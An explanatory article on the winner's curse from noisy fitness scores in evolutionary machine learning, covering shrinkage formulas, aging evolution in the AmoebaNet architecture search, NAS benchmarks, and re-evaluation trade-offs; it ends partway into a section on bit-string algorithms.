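# The winner's curse from noisy fitness evaluation in evolutionary machine learning

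## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually overrated

Evolutionary methods in machine learning search for good designs by keeping a population of candidates and repeatedly creating new ones. They randomly change old candidates (mutation) or combine them, score each new candidate, and use the scores, called fitness, to decide which candidates to keep and which to copy into the next round. A candidate can be anything a computer can alter and test, such as a neural network architecture, a trained model, a checkpoint merged from several models, a prompt for a language model, or a piece of code.

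Every fitness score is a measurement with some error. By chance, some candidates score above their true fitness and others below it, so selecting the top scorers favors the lucky ones. The candidate with the best score will therefore, on average, do worse afterwards than its score suggested. This is called the winner's curse, and it can occur even when the test is unbiased, meaning that each candidate's score is right on average.

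A candidate's real worth, or true quality, is the average score it would get over unlimited fresh evaluations of the kind that matters to the user. The overstatement is its measured score minus its true quality.

### Training noise and evaluation noise

Training noise arises because two training runs of the same design, with different random seeds for the starting weights and data order, produce different networks. Evaluation noise arises during measurement, because the test has a finite number of items or the candidate plays a finite number of random episodes. For plain accuracy, the size of the evaluation noise follows from the binomial formula. If a classifier is right on 90% of all possible images, its scores on random samples of 1,000 images will have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or 0.95 percentage points. Using four times as many images halves the standard deviation.

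Training noise and evaluation noise are easy to confuse in practice. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 runs that trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Final accuracies near 90.5% were about as common as accuracies near 91.0%, so a gap of half a point between two designs could come from the seed alone. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) attributes almost all of the variation between seeds in a standard CIFAR-10 set-up to the limited size of the test set, which makes it mostly evaluation noise. Accuracy in that set-up averaged 94.42%, and a search over seeds found networks above 95%, with more than a tenth fewer errors. According to the analysis, these networks did better on those particular test images but would be no more accurate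 on new ones. This may not hold for less stable kinds of training.

Whether a good seed counts as luck also depends on what the search produces. If the user will run the winning network itself, any real advantage from its seed is part of its true quality. That advantage is lost if the search produces an architecture that someone will then retrain from scratch.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

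Write q for a candidate's true quality and m for its measured score. The simplest useful model is

m = q + ε,

where the error ε averages zero, has standard deviation e and is independent of q. Across the population, true quality has mean μ and standard deviation s. Let both q and ε follow normal distributions. Because they are independent their variances add, so the measured scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²). The fraction s²/(s² + e²) is the reliability of the scores. At 1, the scores differ only because the candidates do; at 0, they differ only by luck.

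The winner's lead depends on how many candidates compete. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all K independent scores fall below x is F(x)^K. Differentiating gives the density of the largest score, K·F(x)^(K−1)·f(x), where f is the density of a single score. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) explains that this raises the average because the factor K·F(x)^(K−1) is below one for low scores and above one for high scores, so probability moves from the bottom of the range to the top. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of the largest of K draws, c, is as follows:

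| Candidates K | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum c | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The expected largest error among K candidates grows slowly with K. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard deviations. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is too high at these sizes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports that for four candidates the approximation gives 1.67, while the exact value is 1.03.

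The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is c·√(s² + e²). To find the real part of it, take all candidates with a given measured score m and ask for their average true quality. Under the normal model this average is a straight line in m, and its slope is the covariance of q and m divided by the variance of m. The covariance is s², since the error contributes nothing to it. Hence

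E[q | m] = μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (m − μ).

The winner follows the same line, because the search picked it by score alone. Once we know its score, learning that it beat the others doesn't change our estimate of its quality. So its expected true lead is the reliability times its measured lead. Hu and Tang note that this is the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority will reappear in their offspring.

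Suppose a search scores 100 equally good candidates with noise of 1 accuracy point, about what the 1,000-image test above would give. The best score will be 2.5 points above the average. The reliability is zero, so none of that lead is real, but a log of the search would still show it as a gain.

If the candidates differ in true fitness, with s also equal to 1 point, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winner scores 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5 points, above the average. The reliability is one half, so about half of that lead, or 1.8 points, is real and the rest is luck. The error in the winner's score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 across searches, so the winning score is too high in about 99 searches out of 100.

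Normality is the weakest assumption here, since mutations often have little effect and occasionally do great damage. Hu and Tang checked the model on language models that rewrite their own instructions, where they could compare the winner's real and measured leads. Across nine settings and test sizes from 8 to 256 items, the ratio between these leads implied by the normal model differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of the normal curve reduced the difference to 0.034. The normal model overestimated reliability where a few rewrites were disastrous. Hu and Tang took the inputs from the same data as the ratios, so this tests the model's form more than its ability to predict. The model also treats the errors of different candidates as independent, but candidates that share ancestors and test items have correlated errors, which usually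 weakens the curse.

### From oil leases to model selection

The idea came from the oil business, where Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, wanted to explain why companies earned so little on their leases in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in their 1971 article "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations". *On Competitive Bidding*, a mathematical treatment of their hypothesis, quotes the article's argument that the highest bidder for a tract of uncertain value tends to be one who has overvalued it. Even if the industry's estimates are right on average, the estimates for the tracts a company wins will therefore tend to be too high. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version in which students bid on a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will be below the jar's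 value and the winning bid above it.

In the score model, an oil auction is the case s = 0. All the bidders estimate the value of the same tract, so their estimates differ only because of error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, turned the situation round. Instead of many bidders and one object they considered one decision maker with many options, which is the position of a search program. They showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof, as Ben-Haim sets it out, is short and needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let w be the option with the best estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

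m_w − q_w ≥ m_w − q_b ≥ m_b − q_b.

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last term averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased and b was chosen by its true value, not by its estimate. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by zero or more on average.

Some evidence from outside machine learning compares this effect with ordinary optimism. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) studied 5,610 decisions about transport projects, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. The chosen projects together cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed only about 24% of the overrun to estimates that were systematically too low, and the rest to selection, which can cause overruns even without such a bias. This split depends on a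 statistical model because the true costs of rejected projects are never observed.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, brought the problem into machine learning practice by studying hyperparameters, the settings that a practitioner fixes before training and usually chooses by their score on held-back data. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, so that they could compute the true error of every model. They then tuned a classifier on each data set by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The average cross-validation error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the procedure was now fitting random variation in each sample.

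Cawley and Talbot's main conclusion was that, in a score used for selection, low variance matters at least as much as the lack of bias that practitioners had prized. A score that is off by a similar amount for every candidate still puts them in the right order, whereas variation from sample to sample can put them in the wrong order even if the score is right on average.

### A report that is too high and a choice that is worse

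The winner's curse can inflate the reported score, so that people believe the selected candidate is better than it is. This overstatement is m_w − q_w. The curse can also make the search keep a candidate when a better one was available. The quality lost is then q_b − q_w, the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the selected one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this second harm overtuning when aggressive optimization of noisy scores picks a configuration that performs worse on new data.

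Smith and Winkler's inequality also implies that, with unbiased scores, the expected loss from the choice cannot exceed the expected overstatement, though it can be far smaller. This is because the overstatement is the sum of m_w − q_b, which averages zero or more, and the loss, q_b − q_w. In the normal model, the overstatement averages c·e²/√(s² + e²), and the loss averages c·s·(1 − √reliability). For 100 candidates and noise of 1 point, these formulas give the following values, in accuracy points.

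| True spread s | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Overstatement | Lead of the truly best | Lost through the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

When the candidates are nearly equal, their scores are mostly noise and the top score is badly inflated, but picking the wrong candidate loses little. When the candidates differ a great deal, noise seldom changes which ones score near the top. The loss is largest in between, when s is about 0.8e, but even there it is only 0.75 points, while the overstatement can reach 2.5. A small loss in points may still be most of the available improvement. At s = 0.25, the best candidate is 0.6 points above average and the selected one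 is less than 0.2 above, so three quarters of the possible gain is lost.

In Smith and Winkler's example, the chosen option's estimate stays inflated even when the choice is usually right. The example has three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. With Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment (the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value) is 0.54. With Δ = 2, the choice is right 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.21. The original paper printed 0.22 for Δ = 1 and showed the disappointment shrinking too quickly as the options moved apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced this to a mistake in the simulation.

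When Cawley and Talbot chose two hyperparameters for a classifier using random validation sets of only 64 examples, the selected models normally performed well on new data, although their validation error was far too optimistic. Selection worked less well when there were more hyperparameters to tune. On thirteen benchmark data sets, they compared a classifier that applies a single scale to all input features with a version that tunes a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so its best setting must be at least as good. Yet on most of the data sets it had a significantly higher error on new data, usually despite a better selection score. On a heart disease data set, its error was 22.8% against 16.7%, so the chosen setting was at least six percentage points worse than the best one. The flexible version was significantly better on one data set,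 of image segments.

A loss of six points is much larger than any in the table, whose figures are for a fixed number of separate candidates with equal noise. An optimizer that adjusts many settings against one small sample can fit that sample's noise much more closely.

Comparisons in an evolutionary loop are often less favourable than the table assumes, because most mutations of a good candidate make it worse. Suppose a single mutant competes with the incumbent, the candidate it must beat, and its true quality is lower by e, one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The mutant wins about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that when it does, the measured gain is too high by 1.53e on average. The log then shows an average improvement of about 0.5e, although true quality has fallen by e.

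Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by blending each one with a prior expectation, which in the normal model is the shrinkage rule above. Ben-Haim objects that a decision maker may not know where to get the prior. In a search with many candidates, the scores provide much of it. Scoring a few candidates repeatedly gives e, and subtracting e² from the variance of all the scores gives s². If e is 1 point and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, then s is 1 and half of any lead is real. If the standard deviation is 1.05 instead, s² is only about 0.10 and the reliability is 9%. This smaller estimate of s² is fragile because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, each with its own error.

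Shrinkage corrects the winner's reported score. If every candidate has the same noise, it doesn't change which one wins, because it pulls all scores toward the average by the same factor and so keeps their order. With unequal noise, the order can change. If s is 1 point, a candidate that scores 3 points above average on a small test with e = 2 has an expected real lead of 0.6 points over the average, while one that scores 2 points above average on a test with e = 1 has an expected real lead of 1.0, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. When the noise is equal, making a better choice requires reducing it, either by using a larger test or by scoring the promising candidates again, and each repeat uses budget that could have gone to a new candidate.

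## Aging evolution and the AmoebaNet architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the design of a network's layers and connections. Scoring a candidate design requires training a network, so scoring every candidate several times takes a lot of computation. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) at Google Brain ran searches that each trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over about seven days. If they had trained each candidate five times, they would have covered only 4,000 designs in the same week. They instead scored each network once and used an algorithm called aging evolution, which removes every candidate from the population after a fixed time, however well it scored. This limits how long a single score can influence the search. The algorithm produced AmoebaNet-A, which they describe as the first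 evolved image classifier to surpass designs by human experts.

### The algorithm and its non-aging twin

The search covers image classifiers that stack many copies of two small modules. The normal cell keeps the size of the image, and the reduction cell shrinks it. Each cell works in five steps. A step takes two earlier results, applies an operation such as a convolution or a pooling layer to each, and adds the outputs. The two cells have 20 inputs in total, and for each one the search chooses which earlier result to use and which of eight operations to apply, so a candidate is a list of 40 choices. The experimenters set the number of cells and their width by hand.

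The program starts with a population of 100 random candidates. It trains each one for 25 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images and measures its accuracy on a selection set of 5,000 withheld images. From then on it repeats one cycle:

1. It draws 25 times at random from the population, with replacement, so the same candidate can come up twice.
2. The candidate with the highest accuracy in this sample becomes the parent.
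3. The program copies the parent's architecture and mutates it. Usually this changes one of the 40 choices. With a probability of 5% it changes nothing, which is the identity mutation.
4. It trains the child from fresh random weights, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.
5. It removes the oldest candidate, the one it trained earliest.

After 20,000 trainings, the program returns the network with the highest accuracy in the run, even if it removed that network earlier.

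Standard tournament selection, which Real and colleagues call non-aging evolution, differs in the fifth step. It removes the worst candidate in the sample, so a candidate with a very high score is almost never removed. In both variants a child inherits its parent's architecture but none of its trained weights, so the luck of the parent's training run doesn't pass to the child. A lucky score does make the parent more likely to be chosen to reproduce, and the two variants differ in how long the parent remains eligible.

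Real and colleagues chose a population size of 100 and a sample size of 25 by trying five pairs of values and keeping the best, so this choice was also a selection from noisy results. They had decided beforehand to leave the tuning runs out of their plots, because including them would have introduced the same selection bias at the level of these settings.

### How long a lucky score counts

Each cycle of aging evolution adds one candidate and removes one, so a candidate stays for 100 cycles. The probability that at least one of the 25 draws picks it is

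1 − (99/100)^25 = 0.222,

and over its lifetime it can expect to enter about 22 tournaments. Suppose that its score is the highest in the population all that time. It then wins every tournament it enters, has about 22 children, and disappears. At an identity rate of 5%, about 1.1 of the 22 children are exact copies, which the program trains and scores again from scratch. These are averages. The chance that even a constant leader leaves no exact copy is (1 − 0.222 × 0.05)^100, or about one in three.

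The number of copies may be somewhat higher. Real and colleagues describe one of their two main mutations as replacing an operation with a random choice from the list. If that choice can be the old operation, one in eight of these mutations also changes nothing, and a constant leader would have about 2.4 exact copies.

Without aging, the top-scoring network keeps its lead until another network beats its score. Suppose all candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The highest of the 20,000 scores is as likely to come in the first half of the run as in the second, so the network leading at the midpoint has an even chance of leading until the end. In those 10,000 cycles it would win about 2,200 tournaments because of one lucky training run, a hundred times the limit under aging. In a real search, better designs would usually overtake it sooner, but they would have to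 beat its lucky score, which is higher than its true quality.

Aging also prevents luck in training from influencing which networks are in the population, because every candidate enters and later leaves on schedule regardless of its score. The population's average score is therefore free of the winner's curse from training noise, although each tournament winner's score is still too high on average. A non-aging population keeps its high scorers, so over the run it fills with networks that were lucky the one time they were trained.

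Real and colleagues conjecture that aging makes the search favour architectures that retrain well. Every network is eventually removed, so an architecture can persist only by passing from parent to child, and the program trains it afresh each time. If a mediocre architecture wins tournaments only when its training is among the luckiest tenth, its chance of breeding in three successive generations is one in a thousand. Training a mutated child is a similar test, because the child keeps 39 of its parent's 40 choices. Non-aging evolution also trains children afresh, but a parent can stay in the population even when its children do poorly. Under the conjecture, the requirement to retrain well is additional information that stops the search from fitting training noise, so the paper also calls the method regularized evolution.

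With the hardware used in the original searches, parents and children were seldom in the population at the same time. The searches ran 450 trainings at once, and each model stayed in the population for only 100 completed trainings. If all trainings took about equally long, a typical parent would have left before its first child had a score.

Because every architecture has a fixed lifetime, the search discards even its best designs. *Hybrid-Quantum Neural Architecture Search for The Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (2025), which applies aging evolution to networks that combine quantum and classical parts, argues that this is safe because the search is statistically guaranteed to return to the lost architecture or find a better one. That is plausible with unlimited time, but it isn't guaranteed in a finite run. In the original search space, only about one child in 300 undoes a particular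 change of operation, and a third of the architectures that lead the population throughout their lifetimes leave no copy. A stronger reason not to worry is that most of such a leader's 22 children differ from it in a single choice, and the history still holds its architecture and score.

### The tests by Real and colleagues

Real and colleagues first compared the two variants on problems small enough for ordinary processors. They trained narrow networks for only four passes through the training images and ran each variant several times in five settings. Three settings used grey-scale CIFAR-10 with search spaces of increasing size, from the 8 operations of the main search to 19 operations and 15 steps per cell. The other two used the original search space with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and with grey-scale ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They measured the average test accuracy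 of the 100 networks with the best validation scores. This measure excludes luck on the validation images but includes any real advantage a network gained from its seed.

Aging evolution ended with significantly higher accuracy in four of the five settings. In the two enlarged search spaces, every aging run beat every non-aging run. The exception was ImageNet, where training was so slow on these processors that the runs were extremely short. That fits the mechanism, since removing the oldest candidates can have little effect before the population has turned over several times, but finding no difference in such short runs is weak evidence. Further small experiments varied the population and sample sizes, and aging did better for most combinations.

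Resources limited the full-scale comparison to three runs. One used aging with settings that had worked well for it in the small experiments, one used the non-aging variant under matching conditions, and one used the non-aging variant with settings from an earlier study. The aging run did best, but with only one run per condition, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from chance. The paper claims only some verification that the small-scale results carry over.

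To test whether aging helps with noise, Real and colleagues replaced the networks with strings of D zeros and ones. A string's true quality is its fraction of zeros. Its score is that fraction plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which matches the noise they had observed in neural networks. Each simulated search could score 10,000 strings. For every D, they tuned the population and sample sizes separately for evolution with and without aging, running 100 simulations for each combination.

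The two variants did about equally well on short strings. Aging was never worse, and its advantage grew with D, which may be because longer strings make comparisons less reliable. Correcting one bit raises true quality by 1/D, while the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or 0.014. A child that is better by one bit therefore outscores its parent 76% of the time at D = 100, but only 53% of the time at D = 1,000. Longer strings also need more corrections within the same 10,000 evaluations, so the experiment changes two things at once.

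The paper calls this result circumstantial evidence and stresses that the simulations don't imitate architecture search. In the simulations, every bit contributes equally and independently to the score, which is hardly true of the parts of a network. The errors are also independent from one evaluation to the next, whereas the real search measures every network on the same images.

### Noise or diversity

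Aging could also help even if every score were exact. Because the search replaces its whole population every 100 cycles, it keeps moving to new designs. A search that keeps its best candidate may get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single mutation improves, even though better designs exist further away. Real and colleagues name both greater diversity and retraining as possible explanations for aging's benefit and don't claim to have separated their effects.

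The bit-string simulations are some evidence that aging helps by countering noise. From any string except the best one, some single change is an improvement, so there are no local optima to escape. But the supplement reports no simulation with the error set to zero, and without that control one can't rule out that aging suits long strings for another reason. The results on networks fit both the noise and the exploration explanations. Aging won most clearly in the largest search spaces, where exploration should matter most, but scores after four passes of training are also very noisy.

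Tabular benchmarks later let researchers run such comparisons with far less computation by storing the results of training every architecture in a small search space. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, trained 423,000 architectures on CIFAR-10 three times each. When a search requests a score, the table returns one of the three results at random, which reproduces training noise. The chosen architecture's final score is its average test accuracy over the three trainings. Averaging removes much of the luck due to the random seed, but the average may include the training whose score led the search to choose that architecture.

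Ying and colleagues ran 100 searches with each variant under the same time limit. The aging variant beat the variant that removes the lowest-scoring candidate, and both beat random search. The ranking was the same on a subset of 64,500 smaller architectures. This is the largest direct comparison of the two removal rules among the studies here, and it measures the quality of the chosen architecture rather than an inflated score. It isn't fully independent, because Real was a co-author. It also doesn't show why the aging variant did better, because the random draws were present in all the runs.

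In *Guided Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search With Efficient Performance Estimation*, Lopes, Santos and colleagues (2022) modified aging evolution but still removed the oldest candidate, giving exploration as their reason. Their search produces several mutants of each parent, ranks them with a quick statistic of the untrained networks, and trains only the top one. Over 50 runs on NAS-Bench-101, it averaged 93.99% test accuracy, against 93.12% for ordinary aging evolution. Because both searches remove the oldest candidate, the gap doesn't measure the effect of that rule.

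White, Nolen and Savani (2020) show the role of noise in such benchmarks more clearly in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*. They compared search methods on the usual noisy tables and on denoised versions that return the average of the stored results. The noisy version of NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 architectures, had 55 local optima for CIFAR-10, while the denoised version had 21. Simple hill climbing, which scores all neighbours of the current design and moves to the best, reached the best architecture from 6.7% of starting points in the noisy version and 47.4% in the denoised one.

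On two other benchmarks, one of them NAS-Bench-101, hill climbing outperformed every other method tested, including aging evolution, once the noise was low. This is evidence against the view that these search spaces require a diverse population. It suggests that noise is the main obstacle, although each search had only 300 evaluations and hill climbing could restart from a new place after getting stuck. The two explanations also overlap. Noise creates false local optima, because a lucky design looks better than all its neighbours. Forgetting the lucky score removes such an optimum, which an observer could also describe as more exploration.

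Running both removal rules on a noisy table and again on its denoised version would separate the two explanations. If aging helps only by limiting luck, its advantage should nearly vanish on the denoised table, and any advantage that remains would be due to diversity. Ying and colleagues compared the two rules on noisy scores, while White and colleagues compared noisy with averaged scores but included only the aging rule. *Understanding Patterns of Deep Learning Model Evolution in Network Architecture Search* (2023) examined which models aging evolution selects as it runs and how that relates to gains in accuracy. According to the paper, no earlier work was known to have characterised the algorithm's behaviour in this way, five years after its introduction. For small image classifiers, there is fairly good evidence that aging beats removing the worst model. Noise is probably part of the reason,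 but its share is unknown.

### The same validation images every time

Retraining an architecture changes the seed but not the validation images, and the search by Real and colleagues used the same 5,000 images throughout. For a classifier that is right on 90% of all images, accuracy measured on a random sample of that size has a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. An architecture whose networks happen to suit those 5,000 images will keep that advantage when the program retrains it. Aging therefore doesn't remove the advantage, and over many generations the search can adapt to the images.

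How much this matters depends on the data. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between validation and test accuracy in NAS-Bench-101, with 10,000 images in each set, and concluded that even a strong search is unlikely to overfit the validation set. But that correlation covers the entire table, including many poor architectures, while a search spends most of its time among good ones, whose true qualities are much closer together. If true quality is normally distributed and the scores have a reliability of 0.8 in the full population, their reliability within the best fifth is only about 0.47, because true quality varies less there while the noise stays the same.

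Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, searched for networks that outline organs in medical scans, where a data set may hold only tens of scans. Among the top 20% of the networks, the rank correlation between the scores from two training seeds was below 0.1. They report a similar result for two different splits of the data into training and validation parts, and show the same kind of disagreement between seeds in NAS-Bench-101. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two trainings estimates the reliability of the scores, so less than a tenth of any lead among these networks would be real. The true figure may be higher, because picking the top fifth by noisy scores can itself lower the correlation.

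Dushatskiy and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by averaging repeated trainings. One version of the search scored each architecture with a single training, another averaged five trainings on different folds of the data, and a third averaged fifteen. All versions had the same total number of trainings, so those that averaged examined far fewer architectures. When the selected networks were retrained with new seeds and new splits, averaging had found better architectures for all four search algorithms tested, which did not include aging evolution. The comparison still shows a limitation of aging, which never averages the scores of repeated trainings and never changes the split.

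*Improving generalisation of AutoML systems with dynamic fitness evaluations* (Evans, Xue and Zhang, 2020) describes a way to vary the data that takes less computation. It modifies TPOT, a program that evolves pipelines of data preparation and classification, using the idea from aging evolution that candidates should keep scoring well when retrained. Standard TPOT scores all pipelines on one fixed set of cross-validation folds. The modified version draws new folds every generation, scores the whole population on them, and uses each pipeline's average score over its lifetime as its fitness. This doubles the number of evaluations per generation when there are as many offspring as survivors, but in equal running time the modified version still gave significantly better results on unseen data across 28 data sets.

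When pipelines are compared by lifetime average, a newborn has one score and an old pipeline may have ten, so the newborn's average is noisier and more likely to be the highest by luck. Evans and colleagues note that younger pipelines survive more easily for this reason, but accept it because the parents of a young pipeline have already done well on earlier folds. Shrinking averages more when they are based on fewer scores would reduce the bias, including in the final choice of the pipeline with the highest average.

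### Choosing the final network

Aging limits which networks can reproduce, but the search still returns the highest-scoring network from its whole history. If 20,000 equally good networks each had an independent error of 0.42 points, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high. Sharing validation images correlates the errors and reduces this excess, while differences between seeds increase it. Removing networks from the population after 100 cycles does not affect the final choice, because the history still includes them.

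Researchers at Samsung AI Center compared aging evolution with their own method, *BRP-NAS* (2020), on NAS-Bench-201. BRP-NAS learns to predict which of two architectures is better and trains each architecture at most once. It needed less than half as many trainings as aging evolution to reach good results, but aging evolution overtook it after enough trainings. NAS-Bench-201 has only 15,625 architectures, so aging evolution often trains the same one several times, and each training is another chance to get a seed that produces a high score.

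To check this, the researchers restricted the table to a single seed, and separately ran a version of aging evolution that could not train the same architecture twice. The advantage of aging evolution was proportional to the amount of seed noise. Including that noise raised the accuracy of the best model found by almost 2 points. Retraining is supposed to expose lucky architectures, but here it gave the search more chances at a lucky result, because the search kept the best result instead of the average. The gain is lost if someone trains the architecture again. *BRP-NAS* describes the effect as an edge case that requires many trainings and high noise, and reports no similar gap when running time per image was limited.

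Real and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring architectures from each run, not only the top one, enlarged them, and retrained them for 600 epochs instead of 25. The new scores don't include the luck of the original seeds, and they measure the architectures at the size users would train. After retraining, AmoebaNet-A had a CIFAR-10 test error of 3.34% with 3.2 million parameters. NASNet-A, the best design from an earlier reinforcement learning search, had an error of 3.41% with 3.3 million. The binomial standard deviation of such an error rate on 10,000 test images is 0.18 points, so these figures don't establish that either network is better. Real and colleagues also caution that the comparison was not entirely controlled.

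ImageNet is a cleaner check on the architecture because the search never used it, so luck on CIFAR-10 images can't inflate the result. AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet with about 87 million parameters, and NASNet-A reached 82.7% with slightly more. AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9% when enlarged to 469 million parameters. The designers used CIFAR-10 test accuracy to guide the selection of a related model, AmoebaNet-C, because they intended to benchmark it only on ImageNet.

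## Measuring again or keeping the first score: results on bit strings

Aging evolution scores each candidate once and limits how long that score counts. A search can instead examine fewer candidates, score each one several times, and average the results.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the spread of true quality, s, and the noise of a single evaluation, e, are both 1 accuracy point, and the budget allows 100 evaluations. Averaging r evaluations per candidate cuts the variance of the error from e² to e²/r, but leaves only 100/r candidates. Let c be the expected maximum for 100/r candidates in the normal model. The winner's expected real lead is c·s²/√(s² + e²/r), and the expected overstatement is c·(e²/r)/√(s² + e²/r).

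| Candidates | Evaluations of each | c | Winner's real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Between the first row and the third, the real lead hardly changes while the overstatement falls by three quarters, so repeats here improve the reported score far more than the choice of candidate. Getting an unbiased score takes only one repeat, which means scoring 99 candidates once, scoring the winner again, and reporting only the second score. The real lead is still 1.77 points. The second score is right on average because it played no part in the selection, although its error still has a standard deviation of 1 point.

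The best way to split 100 evaluations between more candidates and repeated scores depends on the noise. If e is 0.5 points, scoring 100 candidates once gives a real lead of 2.24 points, and scoring 25 candidates four times gives 1.91. If e is 3 points, scoring 100 candidates once gives a real lead of 0.79, and scoring ten candidates ten times gives 1.12, about 40% more.

Splitting the budget equally also wastes repeat evaluations on clearly poor candidates. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, a survey by Jin and Branke (2005), describes several schemes that avoid this. Some give more evaluations to candidates likely to be selected, and others stop sampling once two competitors can be distinguished.

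### Many rough scores or a few accurate ones

An evolutionary search selects many times, so repeating evaluations also reduces the number of rounds it can run on a fixed budget. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, examined how to divide effort between scoring each candidate accurately and scoring more candidates per round. Their analysis showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient, and a case study on aligning digital images supported this.

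A population can partly replace repeated measurement because it contains many similar candidates. If one scores too high by luck, a near relative may score too low, and the errors partly cancel in their effect on the next generation. Jin and Branke call this implicit averaging, as opposed to the explicit averaging of repeated scores. They found conflicting results among studies that compared the two using equal numbers of evaluations. In one study of a genetic algorithm, a larger population worked better. In an analysis of an evolution strategy, a related method for continuous variables, on a simple bowl-shaped function, taking more samples per candidate worked better than producing more offspring. However, when the strategy averaged several parents to produce each child, enlarging the parent population worked better than resampling, provided that the ratio of parents to offspring was right.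 The better choice therefore depends on how the algorithm uses its population as well as on the amount of noise.

The disagreement has continued. In *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, Wang and Lu (2026) argue for using few evaluations per candidate when the total budget is fixed and the rankings are unreliable. They study CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws each generation of candidates from a normal distribution and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best scorers. Scoring every candidate k times divides the number of generations by k. The most important comparisons are often between near-equals at the edge of the selected group, and these need the most repeats. Ranking two candidates correctly 95% of the time takes 22 evaluations of each if they differ by half the standard deviation of the noise, and 87 if they differ by a quarter of it.

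Wang and Lu's method instead gives each candidate the average weight it would receive over the rankings that noise could have produced, so a candidate near the cut-off gets partial weight. It estimates the noise from a few re-evaluations per generation and reuses those estimates later. Wang and Lu report consistent gains on a standard suite of noisy test functions, in reinforcement learning, and in hyperparameter tuning, when the budget was tight and misrankings were common. When rankings are already reliable, the method switches back to ordinary CMA-ES, because smoothing would only weaken selection.

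CMA-ES is a favourable case for scoring each candidate only once, because it rebuilds its population every generation, so a lucky score affects one update and is never compared with later scores. Even so, Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, developed a way to choose the number of re-evaluations while CMA-ES runs.

Some methods put the extra effort into the first score. *Pareto Optimization with Robust Evaluation for Noisy Subset Selection* (2025) modifies an algorithm that searches for good subsets of a larger set and keeps at most B candidates of each size. When there were more than B candidates of one size, the original algorithm repeatedly drew two at random, rescored both and kept the better one, which took 2B extra evaluations per iteration. The modified version makes every first evaluation more accurate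 and then removes the lowest scorer without rescoring any candidates.

### LeadingOnes under noise

Bit strings allow more exact answers, because theorists can prove how long a search takes to find the best string. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, among the simplest they study, keeps a single string of n bits, the parent. In each iteration it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with a small probability, usually 1/n, and scores the resulting child. The child replaces the parent if its score is at least as high.

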